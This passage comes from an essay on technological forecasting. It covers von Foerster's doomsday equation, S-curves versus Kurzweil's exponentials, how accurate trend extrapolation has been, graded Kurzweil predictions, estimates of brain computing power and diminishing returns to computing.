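For three decades the forecast appeared to hold up despite criticism. *Science* printed letters that called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The authors defended their mathematics, and textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography kept citing the equation, usually at face value. In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to MacEachern, population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993.

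The growth rate had peaked thirty years earlier, at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula required only about 1.6 percent that year, so population pulled ahead of the curve. The required rate kept rising, however, and reached 2.1 percent in 1980, when the actual rate had dropped to about 1.8 percent. Population was still above the curve, but its lead shrank from then on. By 2020 the formula required growth of 14 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 1 percent.

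Researchers still disagree about when world population departed from hyperbolic growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) places the change within a few years of the 1960 paper, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence was evident from the late 1970s. *Hominid evolution* (2010), however, fitted a hyperbola with a later doomsday and found no clear deviation even after the growth rate had been falling for more than forty years. A curve with a later doomsday rises less steeply, so the data take longer to contradict it.

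The population data fit a wider range of dates than "plus or minus 5.5 years" suggests. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) discusses how Johansen and Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000 to doomsdays in 2030, 2040 and 2050 by adjusting the exponent to 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can vary the formula, shows a reasonable fit even for a date around 2100. The 5.5 years covered random error around the best curve, assuming that population would keep following a curve of that type.

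The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the failure in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung. Population growth had sped up mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Once child mortality is low, it can't fall much further. Biology also limits how many children a woman can have, and people almost everywhere now say they want about two.

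Von Foerster and his students had called for something similar, a "peoplo-stat" that would work like a thermostat and cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, largely because people wanted smaller families. Rocha (2026) therefore argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that critics who treat the paper as a failed prophecy have missed the joke. He reads von Foerster as expecting social or ecological limits to intervene. That reading is fair to von Foerster, but the equation did fail as a forecast, and many readers had used it as one.

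Rocha was replying to the economist Javier Birchenall, who looked back at the paper in *Science* shortly before the date. The Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that Birchenall thought the mathematics was valid but that the paper mistook a temporary demographic change for a timeless law. He similarly warned that rapid progress in AI may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. When the day came, UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) repeated the confusion between curves by calling the model exponential, although an exponential would not have given a doomsday.

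Positive feedback between population and technology was probably real. Ediev thinks the model may have captured it, and Yakovenko finds that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 fits population well from about 1700 to 2000. This is partly encouraging for singularitarians, because it shows that growth can accelerate for centuries. But the feedback stopped producing acceleration long before the formula reached infinity, because more knowledge no longer led to more births.

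The choice of curve still affects population forecasts. Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola so that it peaks instead of reaching infinity, and he predicts that world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). World population is already about 8.3 billion, according to UN figures cited in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). This doesn't quite refute Yakovenko's forecast, because he used slightly lower World Bank figures, but population can grow very little more before it exceeds his predicted peak on those figures too.

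### Modis and Kurzweil on S-curves

Modis thinks Kurzweil has chosen the wrong curve. In his view, all natural growth is logistic, and an exponential is only the early part of an S-curve. He notes that Kurzweil's forecasts are straight lines "on logarithmic paper". He also objects that Kurzweil cites a high correlation between his curves and the data as proof of a good fit. The example above supports this objection, since an exponential and a logistic would both correlate almost perfectly with the first ten years of data.

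He also argues that Kurzweil's double exponential appears because Kurzweil divides computing performance by price. If performance follows a rising S-curve and price a falling one, their ratio can grow very fast for a while, but it levels off when they do.

Modis then tries to estimate where the ceilings are. For three cases, he estimates what percentage of its ceiling a quantity had reached at the "knee", the point when growth first seemed explosive. He gets 28 percent for world population (or 8 percent if the explosion began in the seventeenth century), 10 percent for the total amount of oil produced in the United States, and 3 percent for Moore's Law. He concludes that a ceiling is always less than a hundred times higher than the knee. Kurzweil's chart puts supercomputers at 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, which Kurzweil treats as a knee. By Modis's rule they can never reach 10²⁵,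 whereas Kurzweil expects 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

This argument depends on locating the knee of the curve, which Modis himself says nobody can define rigorously. In 1978 an observer might have judged growth already explosive and placed the knee at Intel's 8086 processor, which had 29,000 transistors. The rule would then have put the ceiling below 2.9 million transistors, a number Intel's Pentium passed in 1993.

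His three cases have also aged badly:

- **Population.** Modis fitted a ceiling of 9 billion, which is 1.3 billion below the peak the UN now projects. He used only twentieth-century data. Over the longer run, population grew faster than exponentially for thousands of years, which contradicts the claim that all natural growth is logistic.
- **US oil.** If total production follows an S-curve, yearly output rises to a single peak and then declines for good. Output did fall from about 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to 5 million in 2008. Fracking then raised it to more than 13 million by 2024.
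- **Moore's Law.** Modis expected transistor counts to grow by a factor of about 30 at most after 2006. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 681 million transistors that year, and each of the two chips in its Blackwell package has 104 billion, about 150 times as many.

His ceiling for supercomputers remains untested because the fastest machines are still millions of times below it, and his general point that growth must stop somewhere is surely right. But all three ceilings were too low or rested on a decline that reversed. In the oil and chip cases, the reason was a new technique, as Kurzweil would have predicted.

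Kurzweil agrees about each single technology, but he expects the whole succession, "a cascade of S-curves" as Fisher and Severini quote him, to grow exponentially. Suppose each technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every 20 years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the overall curve doubles every two years. If new technologies arrive every 40 years instead, it doubles every four. On the 20-year schedule, a single ten-year delay leaves the curve at about 1/32 of the forecast level at every later date, even if later technologies arrive at the planned intervals. The overall growth rate depends on how often successors arrive and how much better they are, which cannot be inferred from the shape of an individual S-curve.

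Kurzweil needs to explain why the next technology should arrive on time. He argues that as a technology nears its limit, the pressure to replace it grows and more money goes into research. That pressure explains why people look for a replacement, but not when they will find one or whether customers will pay for it. Airlines had good reason to want aircraft faster than the Boeing 707. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but it was so expensive to run that it left service in 2003 without a successor.

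The transistor is a better example for Kurzweil, but it was ready in time because researchers had started on it well before computing needed a replacement for vacuum tubes. Bell Labs demonstrated it in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers were only just beginning. If such early starts are typical, forecasters can learn more from the state of today's candidate technologies, such as chip stacking, than from how regularly past technologies replaced one another.

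Both theories are also easy to keep despite contrary evidence. Modis's supporters can fit a higher logistic ceiling when growth passes the old one, and Kurzweil's supporters can wait for the next technology when growth stalls. Modis at least published ceilings that others could check. Kurzweil's cascade theory would be equally testable if he said in advance how long a gap between technologies would count against it.

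Forecasters can't find a ceiling in early data, so they have to look elsewhere, for instance in physics. Ho and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 had half a percent of the energy efficiency that conventional chips could reach. If efficiency follows a logistic curve towards that limit, the H100 was only about half a percent below a pure exponential. That gap is too small to detect in the data, so the exponential growth up to 2022 is no evidence against a limit that chips could reach before 2045.

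## How accurate trend forecasts have been

Researchers can rarely tell from early data which curve a technology is following, but they can use old forecasts to estimate how large extrapolation errors tend to be. Some have simulated thousands of forecasts from historical prices, and others have graded published predictions that gave a date.

### Replaying old forecasts

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which meant choosing a past date, fitting a rule only to the data before it, forecasting the cost in each later year and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

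One test compared six rules for forecasting cost, including a generalised Moore's Law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's Law close behind. The test slightly favoured Wright's law because it used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

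The two rules scored alike because they make nearly the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for almost every technology. The data therefore can't show whether time or production lowers costs. Nordhaus's third rule, which combines the two, fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when Moore's Law misses, Wright's Law usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. To tell the rules apart, researchers need technologies whose production stopped growing at a steady rate, and the data contain few of those.

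Errors grew with the length of the forecast. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

### A random walk with drift

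Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow this way. When forecasters fit an ordinary trend line, they treat a bad year as a temporary departure and expect the cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed that it never returns. Each year the cost starts from wherever it ended the year before, changes by its usual percentage (the drift, μ) and receives a random shock:

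log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

This is called a random walk with drift. The shocks pile up, so a distant forecast is uncertain even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. In practice she has to estimate it from *m* past yearly changes, and an error in the slope does more damage the further she extends the line. For a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error, measured in logarithms, is roughly

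*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from the misjudged slope.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 simulated forecasts, each based on six years of data and extending up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast or slow progress tend to cluster. Correcting for this clustering made the formula fit the data.

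The table applies the corrected formula to their transistor data. Transistor prices fell by an average of 39 percent a year, *K* is 0.24, and the data cover 37 yearly changes.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in price | 95% range, either way | The same range in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 10-fold | 5 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 37-fold | 7 years |
| 40 | 480 million-fold | 400-fold | 12 years |

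Because the trend is so steep, a 400-fold error in price amounts to an error of about 12 years. If someone in 2005 had expected transistors to reach a certain price in 2045, the formula would give a range of about 2033 to 2057. That is a fairly useful forecast, but it covers only the price of transistors, and nobody has tested the formula over 40 years.

There are two reasons to think the true uncertainty is larger. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. The formula also assumes that the drift never changes. If a price that has been falling by 39 percent a year stops falling for eleven years, it ends up about 245 times higher than forecast. The formula gives a miss that large less than one chance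 in ten thousand, yet Google's Milind Shah described just such a halt in the cost of transistors after the early 2010s. (The decline he described before the halt was slower, so the miss would have been nearer sevenfold.)

Farmer and Lafond answer that several trends in their data did break, and that the errors they measured include those breaks. One of their real forecasts has also held up. They expected solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, to keep getting cheaper by about 10 percent a year. That implied a price of roughly $0.45 per watt in 2019, and the actual price was about $0.38.

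### Damped trends

Many forecasters outside technology dampen a trend as they extend it. They multiply the growth by a number slightly below one, such as 0.95, and multiply it again for each further year. A quantity that has been doubling every two years would grow 1,024-fold in 20 years without damping, but only 68-fold with damping of 0.95.

Forecasts that damp a trend, so that it gradually flattens, have done better than those that don't in forecasting competitions, where researchers run many methods on the same data. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos ran one in 2018, the M4 competition, with 100,000 series drawn mostly from business and economics. The average error was about 12.7 percent with a damped trend and 13.8 percent with an undamped one. A method with no trend, which repeated the latest value after adjusting for the seasons, was slightly more accurate than the undamped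 trend, with an error of 13.6 percent.

This evidence applies only partly to technology. The competition's forecasts for yearly series extended just six years ahead, and few business figures grow as steadily as chips did. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, progress was somewhat slower than forecast at long horizons, which favours damping, but they had little data at those horizons. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies that found the opposite error. Both experts and statistical models had predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

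### The speed curve of 1953

The Air Force chart that Kelly used to argue for built-in trends is one of the best-known successes of extrapolation. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine wrote in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961) that the chart's curve reached orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik 1 was launched on 4 October 1957, and Air Force Magazine gives its speed as 18,000 miles an hour, or about 29,000 kilometres an hour. Stine was writing after the launch, so his account is weaker evidence than a dated chart from 1953 would be.

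Steady percentage growth doesn't give the 1957 date for orbital speed. According to The Technium, the speed record rose from 60 kilometres an hour in 1905 to 1,215 in 1953, which is 6.5 percent a year. At that rate, aircraft would have reached orbital speed in about 2004. Rocket planes were improving faster. On Stine's dates, they went from the speed of sound to twice that speed between 1947 and 1952, but doubling every five years would still have put orbital speed in 1971. The curve had to bend upwards even on logarithmic paper to reach orbital speed by 1957, and Stine confirms that it did. He notes that science-fiction writers who assumed a constant percentage had expected space flight around 1975.

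Stine's explanation of the upward bend in the speed curve closely resembles Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves. Ships, trains and aeroplanes each got faster and then levelled off, but a new kind of vehicle always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Extending the curve, Stine predicted that people would reach orbit in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin did so that April. He also predicted that they would travel at "near-infinite speeds" by 1982, and worried that this date was too conservative. From another curve, he predicted that each person would control as much energy as the sun produces by 1981.

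No crew has broken the speed record that Apollo 10 set in 1969. The Artemis II astronauts came close in April 2026, when they returned from the Moon at 24,664 miles an hour, 130 miles an hour short of the record, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*. The speeds were similar because any capsule that falls back to Earth from the Moon arrives at about 11 kilometres a second. To go much faster, people would need a more distant destination and much more energy, which rises with the square of the speed. The next kind of vehicle needed to continue the speed curves never came. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, dismissed the curves as idle lines joining four or five separate histories.

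NASA's Parker Solar Probe has passed 635,000 kilometres an hour, according to IFLScience's *Artemis II was expected to break several records*, more than twenty times the speed of Sputnik. A defender of the curve could switch to uncrewed probes like this one, but it reached that speed by falling towards the sun, which does not help people travel.

Crewed speed stopped rising in 1969, but past forecasts had given experts reason to expect the curve to continue. In *Conservatives*, Clauser (1967) reported that whenever anyone checked old forecasts of aircraft speeds, engine power or radar range, engineers and scientists had been too cautious. He thought they imagined a natural barrier ahead because the problems in front of them looked so hard.

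The upward bend on a logarithmic scale also made Kurzweil's hardware forecast too high. His 2001 formula gives about 4.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 for that year, and his prediction for 2023 was roughly 600 times too high. A forecast that started from the same value but used the steady doubling time of 17 to 20 months implied by Nordhaus's figures would have been only about 1.5 to 7 times too high.

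### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has published more predictions for specific years than almost any other futurist, and he rates their accuracy highly. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In early 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he gave himself a lower score on a longer list, judging 127 of 147 predictions (86 percent) entirely or essentially correct.

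Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted someone other than Kurzweil to judge the predictions. He first picked ten of the predictions for 2009 at random and graded them himself. In *Assessing Kurzweil* he reported that five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent and one was impossible to classify. He then split the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers to grade them on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the grading, according to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*.

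Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did considerably worse than those for 2009. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 predictions for 2019, and 24 of them graded the whole list.

| Predictions | Judge | Number | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
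| For 2009 | Armstrong alone | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers rated 52 percent of the 2019 predictions plainly false. Many of these concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room, and convincing artificial touch to be widely available. Splitting a book into separate statements counts one mistaken idea many times, so the 67 percent overstates how many independent mistakes he made. But it also multiplied his successes, and the volunteers were mostly readers interested in futurism, who are unlikely to have been hostile to him.

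Much of the gap between the grades Kurzweil gives his predictions and the grades others give them comes from loose wording. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, made this complaint in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, the prediction was wrong, and Rennie pointed out that if it meant people would carry small devices with processors in them, they already did in 2005.

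Rennie found the same elasticity in how Kurzweil defended particular predictions. When a blogger doubted that computer displays built into eyeglasses had arrived, Kurzweil answered that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had also written that people would commonly use software to translate phone calls. He counted this as correct because a few such apps appeared at the end of 2009, but a prediction is nearly impossible to get wrong if one working example is enough to confirm it.

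Rennie also objected to praise for Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a public, networked society. The French state had begun handing out free terminals for its Minitel network in 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil was still right about the internet. Correctly predicting something others also saw coming is a fair part of forecasting, but it isn't evidence for a special method.

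### The bet on the Turing test

One of Kurzweil's predictions has precise terms. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The winner's chosen charity gets the money. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules.

The rules of Ray Kurzweil's 2029 Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor are much stricter than those of the usual chatbot contest. Three judges exchange text messages with four candidates, one computer and three people, and each judge questions each candidate for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. Only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts, according to *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. When newspapers announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing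 test, Kurzweil declined to claim victory, as Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported.

The bet runs until the end of 2029, and Kurzweil looks likely to win it. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, people chatted with a human and a language model at once for five minutes, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Two hours with a determined expert is a far harder test. Still, in October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85 percent, on Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. If a machine passes, Kurzweil will have been right decades ahead about a date that most experts in 2002 thought far too early.

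### Do forecasters pick dates within their own lifetimes?

Critics often suspect that singularitarians predict what they hope to live to see. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that colleagues who predicted that people would upload their minds to computers tended to put it around their own seventieth birthdays. The journalist Joel Garreau wrote about the pattern, and Kevin Kelly named it the "Maes-Garreau law". Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, and 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity.

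Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to test whether forecasters tend to pick dates shortly before their own deaths. For each forecaster whose age they could find, they compared the predicted date with the year in which that person could expect to die. The predicted dates were scattered widely before and after the expected year of death, with no cluster just before it.

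More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. A predicted date that stays about twenty years away decade after decade can't come from a stable trend. Optimistic forecasters have an especially long record of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

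None of this is much evidence for or against Kurzweil's 2029 date. He has kept it for more than twenty years instead of moving it later, and a forecaster's hopes are not evidence against his arguments.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have missed by just as much. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled the opinions of scientists and concluded that a person would first orbit the Earth between 1970 and 1980. I. M. Levitt, the director of a planetarium in Philadelphia, expected people to reach the Moon in about 2000. Gagarin was in orbit three years after the *Look* article, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. In January 1960, when both superpowers had rocket programmes under way, *Look* predicted a person in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both predictions, which came from people who knew what engineers were building, were correct.

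Forecasts that underestimated AI progress have been proved wrong quickly. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. Nineteen years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question above, that no AI would earn A grades on five out of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just scored a D on one of them, and GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam that March.

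Groups of experts have done little better. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert substantially underestimates progress. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

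These examples are also biased, since people remember a sceptic's prediction best when events have made it look foolish. Some sceptics were right, such as the chess player David Levy, who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years and won the bet in 1978. But the institute chose its questions in advance, so its results don't depend on which predictions people remember, and they show that experts on AI have recently leaned towards caution.

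### What can be extrapolated

A 1964 panel discussion that Moore attended shows which quantities suit extrapolation. In a passage quoted by The Technium, Moore recalled three executives' forecasts for about ten years ahead. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse said the industry would fit 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer, which Moore thought ridiculous. Lester Hogan of Motorola said a finished wafer would cost $10. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments said the industry would make 750 million gates a year. Together, the forecasts implied that the entire industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000 in total.

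Knowles was right, and Hogan was close after allowing for inflation and wafer size. Haggerty, whom Moore had considered the most perceptive of the three, was far too low. He had to guess how people would use cheap gates, with no trend to extrapolate, while Knowles and Hogan had forecast what engineers could do with a wafer.

Kurzweil's predictions were also more accurate about hardware than about how people would use it. He correctly predicted that computers would become much lighter and that most people would carry one, but he was wrong, or early, about uses such as teaching. He expected software to do most of it by 2009, leaving teachers to look after motivation and well-being. Audits of other forecasters show the same pattern. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged *MIT Technology Review*'s forecasts of breakthrough technologies to be poor, and recommended watching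 which electronic components were improving rapidly. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that when Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's Law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, every count from the next four years fell inside their predicted range.

Extrapolation works best when a quantity has a fixed unit and a long record, and the forecast covers a shorter span than the record does. Computing power per dollar is such a quantity, and a forecast of it for 2030 deserves a good deal of trust. The first machine to match a human is an invention that happens only once, so there are no earlier data points to extrapolate from. To predict when it will arrive, forecasters have to tie it to a certain level of something they can measure. Kurzweil chose the computing power of the human brain.

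## From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil expected a computer to match the brain in computing power first and in intelligence a few years later. To predict when the first would happen, he needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, which nobody can measure directly.

### How much computing a brain does

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Researchers understood the retina well enough for him to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do the same job, and he scaled that figure up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put the total at 10¹³ operations per second and forecast human-level AI for about 2010.

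In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His 2005 book used 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's mind. His 2024 book used 10¹⁴.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

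- **Modelling the mechanism.** Signals cross the brain's synapses perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model each crossing, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second.
- **Scaling up a part.** This is Moravec's method, applied to the retina or to the part of the brain that handles vision.
- **Physical limits.** A brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.
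- **Communication.** The amount of information that parts of the brain can send one another also says something about how much they compute, though Carlsmith discussed this only briefly.

Carlsmith gave the first method the most weight. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. He also stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

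The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount of computing power. It starts from the 3 × 10¹³ operations per second that $1,000 bought in 2023, based on the price of an H100, and assumes a doubling every two years, slightly slower than the pace since 2016.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Year when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2042 |
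| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 10¹⁴ | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2020 to 2046 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2033 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10²¹ | 2073 |

A hundredfold disagreement about the brain's computing power amounts to 6.6 doublings, which shifts the predicted date by about 13 years if each doubling takes two years. The shift is smaller when hardware improves faster. In 2001, Kurzweil expected computing per dollar to double at least once a year, so the same disagreement would have shifted his date by less than seven years.

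Between 2001 and 2024, Kurzweil lowered by a factor of 200 his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. With a two-year doubling time, that should have brought his forecast date forward by about 15 years, but he kept it at 2029. Hardware in 2023 fell 600-fold short of what he had forecast, and the lower estimate offset much of that gap. He may have had good scientific reasons for the revision, since Carlsmith also found the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones. But since the revision didn't change his date, the date must depend on something other than this estimate.

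### Software and training

The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time, but human-level AI did not follow by 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says that supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations per second in 2008, close to Moravec's date. They had already passed that speed by 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 3.5 × 10¹³.

Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the date depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power an AI needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for computing power. He illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's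 minimum.

Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that a machine needs software as well as hardware, but they expected the software to come once computers were fast enough. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in 2000 that software tends to become slower and more bloated as hardware improves. Carlsmith adds that a machine needs enough memory and fast enough data links, or its processors will sit idle.

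The comparison also leaves out the computation needed for training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a human-level AI could therefore be far too slow to train one.

But training also provides the best reply to Lanier. Training a neural network uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. The difficulty of creating the software then depends partly on how much computing power the training needs, which forecasters can try to estimate, provided that more training keeps producing more ability.

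### Chess ratings and diminishing returns

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubted that ability keeps pace with computing power. In a 2018 series of blog posts for CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, he plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs, which measure playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take 64 percent of the points between them. The ratings rose linearly for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year, while computing power and the efficiency of the programs grew exponentially.

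Felten used this result against Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose that designing machines is like playing chess, so that a machine's skill at design grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, *I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × log *I*

A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 on some scale would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 1,000, because its logarithm is twice as large. Intelligence would grow roughly as *t* × log *t*, barely faster than a straight line, and nothing would explode. Felten did not claim to know that machine design works this way, only that Good had no right to call the explosion unquestionable. (The next section covers related arguments by David Thorstad and Toby Walsh about self-improvement.)

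In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found the same pattern outside chess. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
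| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate up 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

In chess, for example, if each player has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead must examine 10,000 positions, and one that looks six ahead must examine a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into three-dimensional blocks, and halving the blocks' width in every dimension takes about eight times as much computing. While chips kept getting cheaper, forecasters could afford these increases. Thompson and colleagues warn that once chip prices stop falling, each equal gain will cost ten times as much as the one before.

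The study's evidence is uneven. The protein result rests on five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked reported computing power. The oil result comes from one company, BP, because the researchers dropped three others for poor or missing data. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would add more than 220 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100 percent. The model fits the data only because the researchers also assume that drilling became harder over time, lowering the success rate by 14 points every year.

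Computing power probably also gets too much credit. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so some of the benefit of better programs can be attributed to faster machines in a regression. Thompson and colleagues point to experiments in which engineers gave the same program more computing time and got better results. These experiments show that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 88 percent of the progress in chess. They also cite a study that found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat.

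### Whether the scale decides the answer

Readers told Felten that his straight line was an effect of the scale he used. Under the Elo formula, if one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, then

points won ÷ points lost = 10^(*d*/400)

Elo is therefore a logarithm of the odds. A program that gains 50 points a year doubles its odds against a fixed opponent about every 2.4 years, which is exponential growth. Thompson and colleagues' 242 points multiply the odds by four, so the odds grow roughly as computing power raised to the exponent 0.6. Returns still diminish, but much less severely than "exponential input, linear output" suggests.

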